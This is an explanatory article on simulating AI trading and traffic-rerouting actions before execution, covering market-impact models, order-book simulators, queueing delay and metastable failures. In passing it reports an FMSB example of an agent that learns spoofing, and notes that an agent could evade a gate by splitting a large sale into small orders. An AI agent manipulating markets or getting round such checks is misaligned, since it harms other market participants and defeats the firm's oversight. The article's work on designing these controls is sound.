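# Simulating AI trading and infrastructure actions before they run, as a safety control

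## What does it mean to simulate an automated action before it runs?

Pre-execution simulation is a safety control for automated systems that act on financial markets, computer services, communication networks or power grids. Before such a system carries out an action, a separate program tries the action in a simulator and estimates the damage it would do. The action goes ahead only if the estimate stays within a set limit. Trading firms and grid operators used simulators long before modern AI. Simulation matters more now because AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, can act faster than a person can read their proposals, and an agent cannot take back shares it has already sold.

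An AI agent at an investment firm proposes selling one million shares of a company over the next two hours, about a tenth of the number that trade on a normal day. Another agent manages a website that runs in three regions. It has detected errors in one region and proposes sending all of that region's traffic to the other two. Human traders and engineers routinely make decisions like these, usually without harm. But the sale could push the price down far enough to trigger other sales, and the diverted traffic could overload the regions that receive it.

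### The steps of a simulation gate

A simulation gate is a check that runs a proposed action or system in a simulator, then allows, refuses or escalates it based on the result. The following example uses invented figures to show how one might handle the share sale.

1. The gate reads the live state: the current price, the orders waiting at the exchange, recent trading volume, recent volatility (how much the price swings) and the firm's own unfinished orders. That last item is easy to forget. If another agent at the firm already has permission to sell the same share, the gate needs to simulate both sales together.
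2. It copies this state into the simulator, so that the simulated sale meets the same waiting buyers as the real one would.
3. It applies the sale under many scenarios. A scenario is one set of conditions, such as a day with half the normal volume. Each scenario runs twice, once with the sale and once without, because the price might have fallen anyway.
4. It measures the harm. One possible measure is the lowest price without the sale minus the lowest price with it, divided by the lowest price without it. If the share bottoms out at £5.00 in one run and £4.95 in the other, the harm is 1%. This captures market impact, the price change that an order itself causes, along with any further selling that the order sets off.
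5. It compares the harm with a limit. Suppose the firm tolerates 2% and rules out anything above 5%. Writing H for the largest harm in any scenario, the gate allows the sale if H ≤ 2%, refuses it if H > 5%, and escalates it to a person in between.
6. It acts on the result. After a refusal, the agent can propose a smaller or slower sale, which goes through the same steps.

The choice of measure in step 4 matters because a gate that measures only the fall in price will pass a sale that ruins the firm's clients in some other way. For the traffic move, the natural measure is perhaps the share of users' requests that fail.

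The middle band in step 5 exists because people cannot review every action. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on a human to approve every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026). A gate refers only doubtful cases to a person, but it can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a harmful action that the gate allows, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it refuses or escalates. With the same simulator, a stricter limit reduces false passes but increases false alarms, and a trader who receives fifty false alarms a day may well stop reading them.

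### Variance scenarios and cascade scenarios

A variance scenario changes ordinary conditions such as volatility, trading volume or demand. In a cascade scenario, one failure causes others. An action can pass either one and fail the other, and simple arithmetic for the traffic move shows why.

Suppose each of the three regions handles 300,000 requests a second and has capacity for 500,000. After the move, the two remaining regions carry 450,000 each. In a variance scenario with demand 10% above normal, they carry 495,000 each, so the move narrowly passes. In a cascade scenario, a fault disables a fifth of the servers in one of the two regions. Its capacity drops to 400,000, the overload brings down its other servers, and all 900,000 requests a second go to the last region, which can handle only 500,000, so the whole site fails. Without the move, the same fault would have left the region with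 capacity for 400,000 requests a second and only 300,000 to serve, so users would not have noticed it.

The variance scenario changed the incoming load, while the cascade scenario changed the capacity left to carry it. A demand rise of just over 11% would also have overloaded both regions, but a gate that tested only the 10% rise would have allowed the move.

The share sale can fail the other way round. On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, about 2.35 million of these shares trade in two normal hours. On a quiet day before a holiday, with a quarter of the usual volume, fewer than 600,000 trade in that time, and an order for a million may break the price limit by itself. Yet on a normal day the same sale could pass a cascade scenario in which falling prices force indebted shareholders to sell, because few holders of this share have borrowed against it.

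A cascade can also happen when every part is working as designed. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, includes a hypothetical example of this in which two firms trade the same corporate bonds. Each firm uses an agent that learns from its own results and keeps adjusting the prices it offers. If the agents have similar strategies, they may pull back from the market at the same moment and cause a sharp, short-lived price jump.

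### Replay, reactive simulator, emulation and digital twin

What a gate can detect depends on the kind of copy it uses.

A replay tests an action against recorded data, which does not react to the action. For example, the firm could replay the share sale against last Tuesday's recorded orders. A replay takes few resources and uses real data, but Tuesday's buyers keep buying at Tuesday's prices however much the agent sells. The replay therefore omits market impact unless the tester adds an estimate by hand, and this omission can hide serious faults. In its corporate-bond case, FMSB also describes an agent that treats a price movement as a signal to trade, does not recognise that its own orders caused it, and trades faster, which moves the price further. This loop cannot start in a replay because the agent's orders do not change the recorded prices.

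In a reactive simulator, the rest of the system responds to the tested action. For example, a program might imitate an exchange and several hundred traders. When the agent's sale lowers the price, some of the artificial traders buy at the lower price and others sell to cut their losses. The simulation can therefore show the feedback loop, but the result is only as accurate as the rules that govern the artificial traders.

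Emulation means running a system's real software on substitute machines instead of modelling its behaviour. Network engineers can load the software and settings from their routers, the devices that direct traffic, onto virtual machines, apply a change, and see the resulting routes. This can expose a bug in the router software that a mathematical model of the network would not contain. Emulation is less useful for predicting overload if the substitute machines carry no realistic traffic.

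A digital twin is a simulator or emulation kept up to date with data from one particular live system. For example, a grid operator's computer model becomes a digital twin when sensors continually update its line loads and switch positions. The term does not specify how the copy works internally. Breeden raised the possibility of a digital twin of the whole financial system, which central banks could use to simulate how its participants interact.

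All four leave a reality gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the live system does. A digital twin narrows the part of the gap caused by old data, but not the part caused by wrong assumptions.

### Before release or before each action

A gate can approve a whole system or a new version before release, or it can check each action before it runs.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes how to check each automated action in data centres, networks and the energy systems that supply them. Sensors report the state of the equipment, an agent decides what to do, and a digital twin validates the decision before other systems carry it out within fixed constraints. Cruzes, a network engineer writing in a personal capacity, presents this as a tutorial and a reference design, so the paper explains where the check belongs but is not evidence that it prevents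 harm.

The share sale and the traffic move can both wait half a minute for such a check, but a trading program that responds to price changes within millionths of a second cannot, because the price would no longer be available. In FMSB's example of a currency-trading system, the firm keeps the output of language models several steps away from the market because the models are too slow. A gate that has to simulate a market many times would usually be even slower. Very fast systems can therefore have only the approval before release, with simpler checks on each order. The same applies to the protective devices that disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second.

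A firm can get some of both when it splits a large order into many small ones, as trading systems commonly do. Before it starts selling a million shares, for example, it can simulate the plan once and leave the small orders to a fast program that it tested before release.

Approval before release has to cover every condition the system will meet, perhaps for months. It also loses its meaning if the system keeps learning, because the version that trades in March is not quite the one that passed in January. For models that update on live data, FMSB proposes testing the updating process like that of any other such model and adding real-time controls. A check on each action has the large advantage of starting from the current state, but its result goes out of date. In the traffic example, a 12% rise in demand between the snapshot and the move would take both regions past their capacity. An approval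 should therefore expire, and do so quickly if conditions are changing.

### How the gate differs from other safeguards

A hard limit is a fixed rule, such as a maximum order size, that a system enforces without simulation. FMSB lists price collars (which block orders too far from the current price), order-size limits and limits on a firm's total position. These sit outside the AI and apply before its output reaches the market. A hard limit works in microseconds and stops an absurd order even when the simulator is wrong or switched off. But it doesn't account for context. An order-size limit of 10,000 shares will allow the million-share sale if the agent sends it as 200 orders of 5,000, whether the market is busy or quiet. A simulation gate adds a check for harm that depends on the state of the system.

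Staged rollout means releasing a change to a small part of the live system first and widening it if nothing breaks. Because it uses the real system, it can reveal faults that the simulator's builders didn't know about. The website agent, for example, might move 1% of the traffic and check for problems before moving more. But some failures appear only at scale. The cascade described above starts near full load, so moving 1% of the traffic would not reveal it.

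Market circuit breakers halt trading in a share, or in a whole market, once prices have moved by a set amount. They catch harm that no single firm's gate could detect, such as the combined effect of a hundred firms each making a modest sale that looks safe on its own. However, they act only after prices have fallen. Breeden said the Bank can also use its experiments with simulated markets to explore whether AI trading needs a similar guardrail to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

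Monitoring after the fact is the best of these at finding patterns over time. FMSB gives the example of an agent that discovers, without anyone intending it, that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders to trade. This is a form of market manipulation called spoofing. Each order may satisfy every hard limit and barely move the price in a simulator, so the pattern is visible only in the record of past orders.

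Firms seem to neglect this last safeguard. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that UK financial firms reported stronger controls on AI before deployment than after it. The common controls were human approval, reviews before deployment and checks on suppliers, which are not evidence that firms simulate actions.

### How far AI agents now act on their own

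In the same June speech, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. Her evidence was FMSB's February review, which drew on discussions with practitioners. The practitioners reported no fully autonomous AI in trading and, as far as they understood, no direct use of generative AI for trading.

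Newer figures point the same way. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, published a survey of 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results, which overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
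|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

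These numbers describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Those firms include insurers and others that may hardly trade. The numbers also seem to conflict with a June 2026 report, cited by CIO Dive, in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The conflict probably depends largely on what "autonomy" means. An agent that acts within predefined rules is autonomous in a loose sense, and nearly half of the UK firms have one.

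Trading can be heavily automated even when AI agents have little autonomy. According to FMSB, many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, with AI supplying forecasts or choosing where to send an order. A simulation gate is as relevant to those systems as to an agent built on a language model.

In infrastructure, conventional automation has long acted without waiting for people: load balancers steer traffic away from failing servers, and protective devices cut off faulty power lines. It is less clear how often AI agents have the same freedom. The UK survey provides only indirect evidence, from one sector. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the AI systems that financial firms reported, and DIGIT lists coding agents among the most widely deployed types. But the survey does not separate writing code for an engineer to review from rerouting a region's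 traffic unasked. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of agents that interact, which is a reason for caution about granting them more freedom.

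## How does a simulator predict what an order will do to a market?

To check the million-share sale, a gate needs an estimate of how far the sale would lower the price. A formula gives a rough estimate immediately, and a simulated exchange can give a more detailed one. Both depend on how an exchange matches buyers with sellers.

### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a live list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. An offer with a stated price is a limit order, and it waits in a queue with other orders at the same price. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, and the lowest price any seller asks is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and their midpoint is the mid-price. A trader who doesn't want to wait sends a market order, which trades immediately with the best-priced orders on the other side, starting with the oldest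 at each price.

Suppose buyers are waiting for 8,000 shares at £5.00, 12,000 at £4.99 and 15,000 at £4.98. A market order to sell 30,000 uses up the first two queues and takes 10,000 shares from the third. The seller gets £4.989 a share on average, and the best bid falls by 2p to £4.98 before anyone has reacted.

The order book rarely holds enough waiting buyers for a million shares, so the agent sends small orders over two hours and relies on new buyers arriving. The price then depends mostly on other traders. Market impact is the net result of some traders noticing the steady selling and lowering or canceling their bids, while others buy because the share has become cheaper.

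### The square-root law

For large orders that traders split up in this way, a short formula describes the average impact:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number that trade in a day, σ (sigma) is the daily volatility, and Y is a constant of roughly 1. Because of the square root, an order four times as large has only twice the impact. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, count the square-root law among the most robust findings about how markets work, since it holds across assets, exchanges and periods.

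If Y = 1 and the million shares are 10% of daily volume on a normal day with 2% volatility, the impact is 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. In a variance scenario where volatility triples and volume halves, the order is 20% of daily volume and the impact is 6% × √0.2, or about 2.7%. A gate with a single limit of 1% allows the sale on the normal day and refuses it in the variance scenario. Most of the increase in impact comes from volatility. If only the volume had halved, the impact would have been about 0.89%, and the gate would still have allowed the sale.

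The square root also means that a refused order has to shrink a lot before it can pass. To get the impact below 1% on the turbulent day, the agent would have to cut the sale to about 139,000 shares, because reducing the impact by a factor of 2.7 means reducing the size by a factor of about 7. The gate also has to apply the formula to the whole order. Otherwise the agent could get past it by splitting the sale, as it could with an order-size limit, because a single order of 5,000 shares has an impact of only about 0.04% on the normal day.

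The best evidence for the square-root law comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which uses Tokyo exchange records from 2012 to 2019 that link every order to a trading account. Sato and Kanazawa treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from one account as a single large order. They then estimated the power of order size that best fits the price impact in 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock in one of two periods. The law implies an exponent of 0.5, and the estimates averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071.

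Most of that scatter comes from the limited amount of data rather than from differences between shares. Sato and Kanazawa generated artificial prices that obeyed the law exactly, measured them in the same way, and got the same average, 0.489, and nearly the same scatter, 0.062. The exponent also averaged 0.493 across 1,293 individual traders, though with more scatter.

The constant Y is much less settled. In Tokyo it averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.5 across traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found a Y of 0.69 for Apple shares, with an exponent of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.66). Apple's public order data does not identify traders, so Vasaikar inferred which trades belonged to the same large order. Earlier work suggests that this roughly doubles Y, which would make the true value about 0.34. The study was done by one independent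 researcher, covers only one share, and reports impacts that correspond to orders below 1% of daily volume.

These differences are large enough to change the gate's decision:

| Value of Y | Impact on the normal day | Impact on the turbulent day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Apple, corrected) | 0.22% | 0.91% |
| 0.84 (Tokyo, average by share) | 0.53% | 2.3% |
| 1 (the example) | 0.63% | 2.7% |
| 1.5 (Tokyo, average by trader) | 0.95% | 4.0% |

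With the lowest value of Y, the sale passes a 1% limit even on the turbulent day. A firm should therefore estimate Y from its own past orders if it has enough of them. The formula gives an average, and a single sale can go much worse. The turbulent case is also an extrapolation, because the evidence mostly covers orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume.

### Why the cause of the law matters

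Researchers still disagree about why the law holds, and the explanations imply different places where it might fail.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts from the fact that past price changes barely help to predict future ones. If a trader's repeated orders pushed the price in a predictable pattern, other traders would remove the pattern by profiting from it. The trader's remaining impact is a series of unpredictable steps that add up like a random walk, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. The same reasoning gives an impact closer to proportional to order size for someone who trades on good short-term information.

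Bouchaud and his co-authors at the investment firm Capital Fund Management object that typical distance differs from average movement in one direction. A random walk can end far from its starting point and still have an average movement of zero. They argue that for typical distance to become average movement, market participants would have to work out which anonymous trades come from the same trader, which they find implausible. On one reading of Bonart's argument, an isolated order, placed long after the trader's previous one, should not follow the law. That does not seem to fit the data from Bouchaud's firm, although he and his co-authors say the point needs another look. They expect the explanation to lie in the volumes that buyers and sellers have to balance, but have not yet derived the law from this.

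If Bonart is right, the formula is least reliable for a new AI agent. Bonart applies the argument only to steady trading that the market has had time to adapt to, and explicitly excludes one-off interventions. An agent with strong forecasts would also be a problem. Suppose a firm measures the price impact of the agent's orders at 1% of daily volume and then lets it trade 10%. The square-root law predicts 3.2 times the impact, while a proportional law predicts ten times.

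### Selling fast or slowly

The agent also has to choose a pace. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trace the standard treatment to Almgren and Chriss, who described the choice as a trade-off between expected cost and risk. Selling fast has more impact. Selling slowly leaves the firm holding shares for longer, and their price may fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the sale. The Almgren-Chriss method picks the schedule that minimises

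expected cost + λ × variance of the cost

where λ (lambda) is larger for a firm that dislikes risk more. In the basic version, part of the impact grows in proportion to the speed of trading. A firm that ignores risk (λ = 0) then sells at an even pace over all the time it has, and a more cautious firm sells more at the start.

If the agent sells the million shares evenly, the standard deviation of its average price is the daily volatility times √(T/3), where T is the length of the sale in trading days. With 2% volatility, this price risk is about 0.56% for a two-hour sale and 1.2% for a sale that lasts the whole day. The day-long sale is riskier, but it runs at less than a quarter of the speed, so the part of the impact that depends on speed falls by the same factor.

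The square-root law is hard to reconcile with the Almgren-Chriss assumption that selling more slowly reduces impact. Bouchaud and colleagues stress that an order of a given size has about the same impact whether the trader makes up 0.1% or 1% of market volume while selling. If that were true at every speed, selling slowly would add risk without reducing impact. It presumably isn't true for an order that empties the visible book at once. But within the usual range of speeds, a gate that uses the Almgren-Chriss assumptions may overestimate how much an agent reduces impact by slowing down. If the gate refuses a sale, reducing its size is therefore a more dependable fix than slowing it down.

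### Why replay understates the harm

A replay can measure the cost of using up the waiting orders, as in the 30,000-share example, but the recorded traders do not react to the sale. Suppose the agent splits its sale into 5,000-share orders and the recorded best bid always holds at least 5,000 shares. Every order then trades at the best bid, and the replay shows no impact whether the agent sells one million shares or ten million.

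Ardaiz and colleagues used recorded Bitcoin order books from January 2023 to compare trading programs. Each test sold 20 units, nearly as much as the ten best price levels typically held in total (20.9 units). Selling everything immediately cost 0.21 basis points (0.0021%) on average. Spreading the sale out in equal parts cost more, 0.39 basis points, partly because the set-up penalised late sales.

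On a live exchange, other traders would see almost all the visible bids disappear, and many would lower their own. Ardaiz and colleagues say that their replay omits this feedback, and they did not design it as a safety check. A gate built on such a replay would allow almost any sale and favour the most abrupt one.

### A queue-reactive simulator, step by step

In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi built a reactive simulator that a tester can send orders to. It extends the 2015 queue-reactive model, in which the chance of each kind of event depends on the current queues. They tested it on Intel, Verizon, AT&T and Pfizer, four US shares that trade at around $30. These shares nearly always have a one-cent spread, the smallest the exchange allows, which makes the order book simpler to model.

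The first step reduces the book to two numbers, the spread and the imbalance. If B is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and A the number at the best ask, then

imbalance = (B − A) / (B + A)

With 8,000 shares at the bid and 2,000 at the ask, the imbalance is 0.6, and the price is more likely to rise next. Noble and colleagues sort the imbalance into 21 bins, so each bin has plenty of examples. A full description of every queue would have so many combinations that most would rarely occur in the data.

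Using data from December 2023 to December 2025, they then estimated how often a new order, a cancellation or a trade came next in each state, how long it took and how large it was. The simulator looks up the current state, draws the next event, its timing and its size at random from these estimates, updates the book and repeats. The estimates exclude the first and last half-hour of each day, so a gate should not use them for a sale at the open or the close, when trading is busier. In Vasaikar's Apple data, trading volume at the edges of the day was 5.8 times the midday level.

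The third step concerns races between traders. In the original model, events arrive at random times, but real events come in bursts. Noble and colleagues found a peak in the distribution of gaps between events at about 29 microseconds, roughly the time a message takes to travel from the exchange to a trader's computer and back. About a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it. Some of these are coincidences, and others come from traders racing to act on the same signal.

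The simulator can therefore draw its waiting times from the real pattern. If another event follows the tested strategy's order within the round-trip time, a competing order may have arrived first, and the strategy's order may not trade. This matters a great deal to a very fast strategy but hardly affects a two-hour sale. It does not change the path of simulated prices.

The last step adds a memory of past trades. In the original model, the price moves while a large order is trading and then stays where it is. In real markets, part of the move usually reverses. Noble and colleagues keep a running score of recent trades:

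φ = sum over past trades of direction × √size × (1 + age / 50 seconds)^(−3/2)

A trade's direction is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. A trade keeps about 35% of its weight after 50 seconds and 2% after ten minutes. When recent trades have mostly been sales, φ (phi) is negative, and the simulator multiplies the relative chance of a purchase by e^(0.036 × |φ|).

As the agent keeps selling, artificial buyers arrive more often, so each further sale moves the price less. When the agent stops, the extra buyers keep arriving for a while and push the price part of the way back up. Without the memory, impact grew in proportion to the volume sold and did not reverse. Adding it made the average impact over 500,000 simulated orders grow more slowly as volume rose, and then partly reverse.

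Noble and colleagues chose the strength of the memory, 0.036, to match a theoretical square-root curve, so this curve is not independent evidence for the square-root law. As a cross-check, they estimated the memory from the sequence of real trades and got a similar shape that fades more slowly in the first few minutes. They did not compare the simulated impact with that of real large orders, but they recommend that firms with records of such orders use them.

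### What the queue-reactive simulator matched

Before adding the race timing and the memory to the simulator, Noble and colleagues simulated 1,000 trading hours and compared the results with the Pfizer data. The simulator reproduced the mix of events, of which about 97% are new orders and cancellations. It also matched the average trading volume, the average volatility over five-minute periods, and the distribution of five-minute price changes up to about five cents in either direction.

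Real prices made moves of more than five cents more often than simulated prices did. Simulated hourly volume also varied less than real volume, because the simulator reproduces average conditions and not the difference between busy and quiet days. Both errors are dangerous for a gate because they make thin markets and sharp falls look rarer than they are. Noble and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the extensions added. The memory pushes prices back towards where they were, so it seems unlikely to have made large moves more common.

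The simulator was more informative about profit. Noble and colleagues tested a strategy that trades on a forecast over several minutes. When they switched market impact off, the strategy's profit kept rising as they raised its position limit. With impact on, profit levelled off or fell.

They then tested a faster strategy that trades on order book imbalance. In one version, the memory included only other traders' trades, and in the other it also included the strategy's own. Leaving out the strategy's own trades overstated its profit, and the error grew with the size of the position. A firm that ranks strategies by profit in a simulation that ignores their effect on the market will therefore tend to pick those that move the market most.

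### Agent-based simulators

Unlike the queue-reactive simulator, which uses only order frequencies, an agent-based simulator contains artificial traders that follow programmed rules, and their orders determine the price. A widely used academic example is ABIDES, short for agent-based interactive discrete event simulation. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated exchange with realistic message delays and traders that a researcher can program, mainly for simulating one stock within a single day.

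A firm could stress-test the million-share sale by changing the population of artificial traders, for example by removing half of the market makers, the traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell. Past frequencies cannot describe a market whose participants have changed. The main attraction of an agent-based simulator is that it lets the firm at least try to estimate how such a market would respond. It also suits sell-offs in which many trading agents react to one another.

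But someone has to choose the rules and tune them. Zhong and colleagues estimate, from the running time of one published method, that fitting an agent-based simulator to one day of data for one share can take about 155 hours on a 40-core computer. When they gave an automatic tuning method one hour to fit ABIDES to an hour of Chinese market data, the simulated price still differed visibly from the real one.

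Zhong and colleagues' own simulator, EvoMarket, needed 12 seconds and had about a tenth of the error. It achieves this by adding corrective orders at regular checkpoints to pull the simulated order book towards the recorded one. The close fit is therefore weak evidence of how the market would respond to a new order, because there is no record of that response to pull towards. To simulate a sudden wave of buying or selling, they had to supply an assumed state of the book after the shock, with random noise added. They did not compare the result with a real event.

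### Generative models trained on orders

A newer kind of simulator uses the method behind language models. It converts each order or cancellation into a token, a number from a fixed vocabulary, and learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. A conventional matching program then carries out the predicted orders and updates the order book.

*TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained at J.P. Morgan on 10.7 billion tokens from more than 9,000 US shares. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese shares. M3 uses a starting snapshot of the order book as well as the stream of events, while TradeFM uses only the stream.

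Both models reproduce general features of real prices that simpler models tend to miss, such as the clustering of turbulent periods. They also generate large moves. Kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme price changes occur, is 3 for a bell curve. Over five-minute periods, it was 12.2 in the real Chinese data and 14.1 in M3's simulations. This is encouraging for a gate, since the queue-reactive baseline produces few extreme moves.

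The simulations are short, however. TradeFM's main tests ran for 1,024 events, which is two to five minutes of trading in a popular share. M3's price changes also differed more from real ones over longer intervals. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 0.10 for ten-second changes and 0.36 for two-minute changes. A two-hour sale would need a much longer simulation than either team tested.

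Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues also ran only modest stress tests. They took one sample share, added buy or sell orders at ten times the normal frequency and averaged ten simulations. The price rose when they added purchases and fell when they added sales. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a simulator that gets the direction right could still be wrong about the size of a fall by a factor of five. The researchers list validation for uses such as stress testing as future work.

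Zhang and colleagues' stress test multiplies the new orders on one side of the market by 5, 10 or 20. Although the test uses a generative model, it makes this change to a sequence of orders that the model has already generated. The artificial traders therefore do not react to the added orders, which is the same limitation a replay has.

In a separate experiment, the same team let the model generate new orders in response to large ones. Each large order was 0.1% to 1% of daily volume, split into 20 parts over five minutes. The impact grew with the executed size to the power of 0.53 for purchases and 0.52 for sales, close to the 0.5 of the square-root law. Nobody had programmed this curve into M3, so it is better evidence than the fitted curve in the queue-reactive simulator.

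But an exponent describes only how impact changes with size. If M3's value of Y were half the real one, the exponent would match the law just as well, but a gate would underestimate the impact of every sale by half. Zhang and colleagues compared their result with the law's exponent, not with the impact of real orders. Their largest order was also a tenth the size of the million-share sale, relative to daily volume.

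### Checking a predicted response against real orders

Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, came closer to checking predictions against real outcomes. They used a trained forecasting model rather than a full simulator, and measured how its prediction changed when they added an artificial message, such as a market order or a cancellation, to the recent history. They then grouped 9.8 million real messages from seven Nasdaq shares by type and size, and compared the model's average prediction for each group with the price change that followed. The predicted and actual changes had the same direction in 97.2% of the groups with a noticeable effect, and they ranked the groups in almost identical order.

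These are averages over many events. For individual messages, adding the estimated impact to a statistical model raised the proportion of price variation explained only from 3.75% to 3.78%. The estimates were also better at ranking effects than at measuring their size, and the scale of the effects differed by a factor of about 2.5 between stocks. A gate that compares a predicted percentage with a limit depends on the size estimate, which is less reliable than the ranking. The test also covered only single messages and the next 100 events, not a sale that lasts for hours.

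Even real data cannot fully show how much a sale moved the price. Traders often sell because they expect the price to fall, so a fall after a sale is partly caused by the sale and partly what the trader correctly predicted, and nobody can observe what the price would have done without the sale. Linna and colleagues also tested their model against an agent-based simulator, which can produce prices both with and without the sale. They point out that agreement with a simulator shows only that the model is consistent with that simulator's rules.

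A trading firm can test these predictions better than most researchers can, because it knows which small orders belonged to each of its large ones and why it placed them. It can run the gate on those past orders and compare the predicted impact with what happened, ideally using sales that weren't prompted by a price forecast, such as those made to fund client withdrawals. If the gate predicted an average fall of 0.3% and the price typically fell by 0.6%, the firm knows to halve its limit or correct the simulator.

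## How does a simulator predict overload when traffic is moved?

A website slows down well before it runs out of capacity. In the traffic example, each of the three regions normally runs at 60% of its capacity of 500,000 requests a second. If the agent drains one region, sending all of its traffic to the other two, they each run at 90%. Both are still below their limit, but requests queue, and the wait grows much faster than the load.

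### How delay grows with load

The simplest queueing formula gives the average time between a request's arrival and the server's reply:

mean time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

Service time is how long the server works on one request, and utilisation is the share of its capacity in use. The formula assumes that one server takes requests in order of arrival, and that both the service times and the gaps between arrivals vary randomly, following exponential distributions. Engineers call this an M/M/1 queue.

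Suppose each region has 10,000 servers, each with its own queue, and a request takes 20 milliseconds of work. At 60% utilisation, the mean response time, including queueing, is 2.5 service times, or 50 milliseconds. If traffic rises by half, utilisation reaches 90% and the mean response time quadruples to 10 service times, or 200 milliseconds.

In the variance scenario that the move narrowly passed, the two remaining regions run at 99% of capacity, and the mean response time reaches 100 service times, or two seconds. A gate that measures delay would probably block the move. The exact figures depend on the site's design. If many servers share one queue, delay stays low until the load is closer to the limit and then rises more abruptly.

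### Retries can turn a delay into an overload

A browser or other client gives up on a request after a set time, the timeout, and often sends it again. In an M/M/1 queue, the share of requests that take longer than a timeout t is e^(−t / mean time). With a timeout of 320 milliseconds, about one request in 600 times out at 60% utilisation, and about one in five at 90%.

If clients retry each of those requests once, the load on the two regions rises from 90% to 108% of capacity. Requests arrive faster than the servers can finish them, so the queue grows without limit. Within seconds, nearly every request times out and is retried, which raises the load to 180%.

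A replay would miss the retries caused by the new delay, because the recorded clients never experienced that delay. It misses market impact in the same way. The gate needs a reactive simulator with artificial clients that have timeouts and retry rules.

AI agents can also be the clients that retry. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, describes a case where many agents lose their model provider at once and retry at the same fixed interval. Its test script simulates 100 agents switching to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each agent retried once a second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute. The suggested fix is exponential back-off with jitter, in which each client waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that the retries don't arrive together.

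### Metastable failure

If the agent notices the errors and undoes the move, each overloaded region again receives 300,000 new requests a second, but its queue is still so long that every request times out. Every client then retries once, which doubles the load from 60% of capacity to 120%. The region therefore stays overloaded even though the extra traffic is gone. Its servers work at full speed, but mostly on requests whose clients have already given up.

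This is a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger ends. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common framework for such failures, which had looked unrelated. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and health-care researchers already knew of similar problems.

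In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and the outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. At least four of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable failures. The researchers selected cases that fitted the definition, often from reports with little detail, so their figures don't measure what share of all outages are metastable, but they do show that such failures recur among severe outages.

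Huang and colleagues also derived a simple safety condition:

safe load = normal capacity / maximum amplification

Amplification is the factor by which the sustaining effect multiplies the load or reduces the capacity. With one retry per request, amplification is at most 2, so a region that normally receives fewer than 250,000 requests a second will recover once the trigger ends. Each region of the example site receives 300,000, so the site is vulnerable before the agent acts. To stay below the safe load with one region drained, all three regions would have to run at a third of their capacity on normal days. Operators knowingly run above the safe load because spare capacity is expensive.

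Limiting retries is easier. If clients can retry at most 10% of requests, undoing the move brings each region to 66% of capacity, and the queues drain. The move is still a bad idea because it would put the regions at 99% of capacity.

Researchers disagree about how much back-off helps. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A long enough surge left the server permanently overloaded. Exponential back-off, which makes clients wait longer after each failed attempt, removed the problem. Serving original requests before retries worked even better because it avoided the longer waits. In the experiments on a replicated database in *MSF-Model* (Habibi, Lorido-Botran and colleagues, 2023), back-off alone was not enough because it spreads retries out without adjusting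 them to the remaining capacity. The safest course for a gate is to simulate the retry rules that the site's clients use.

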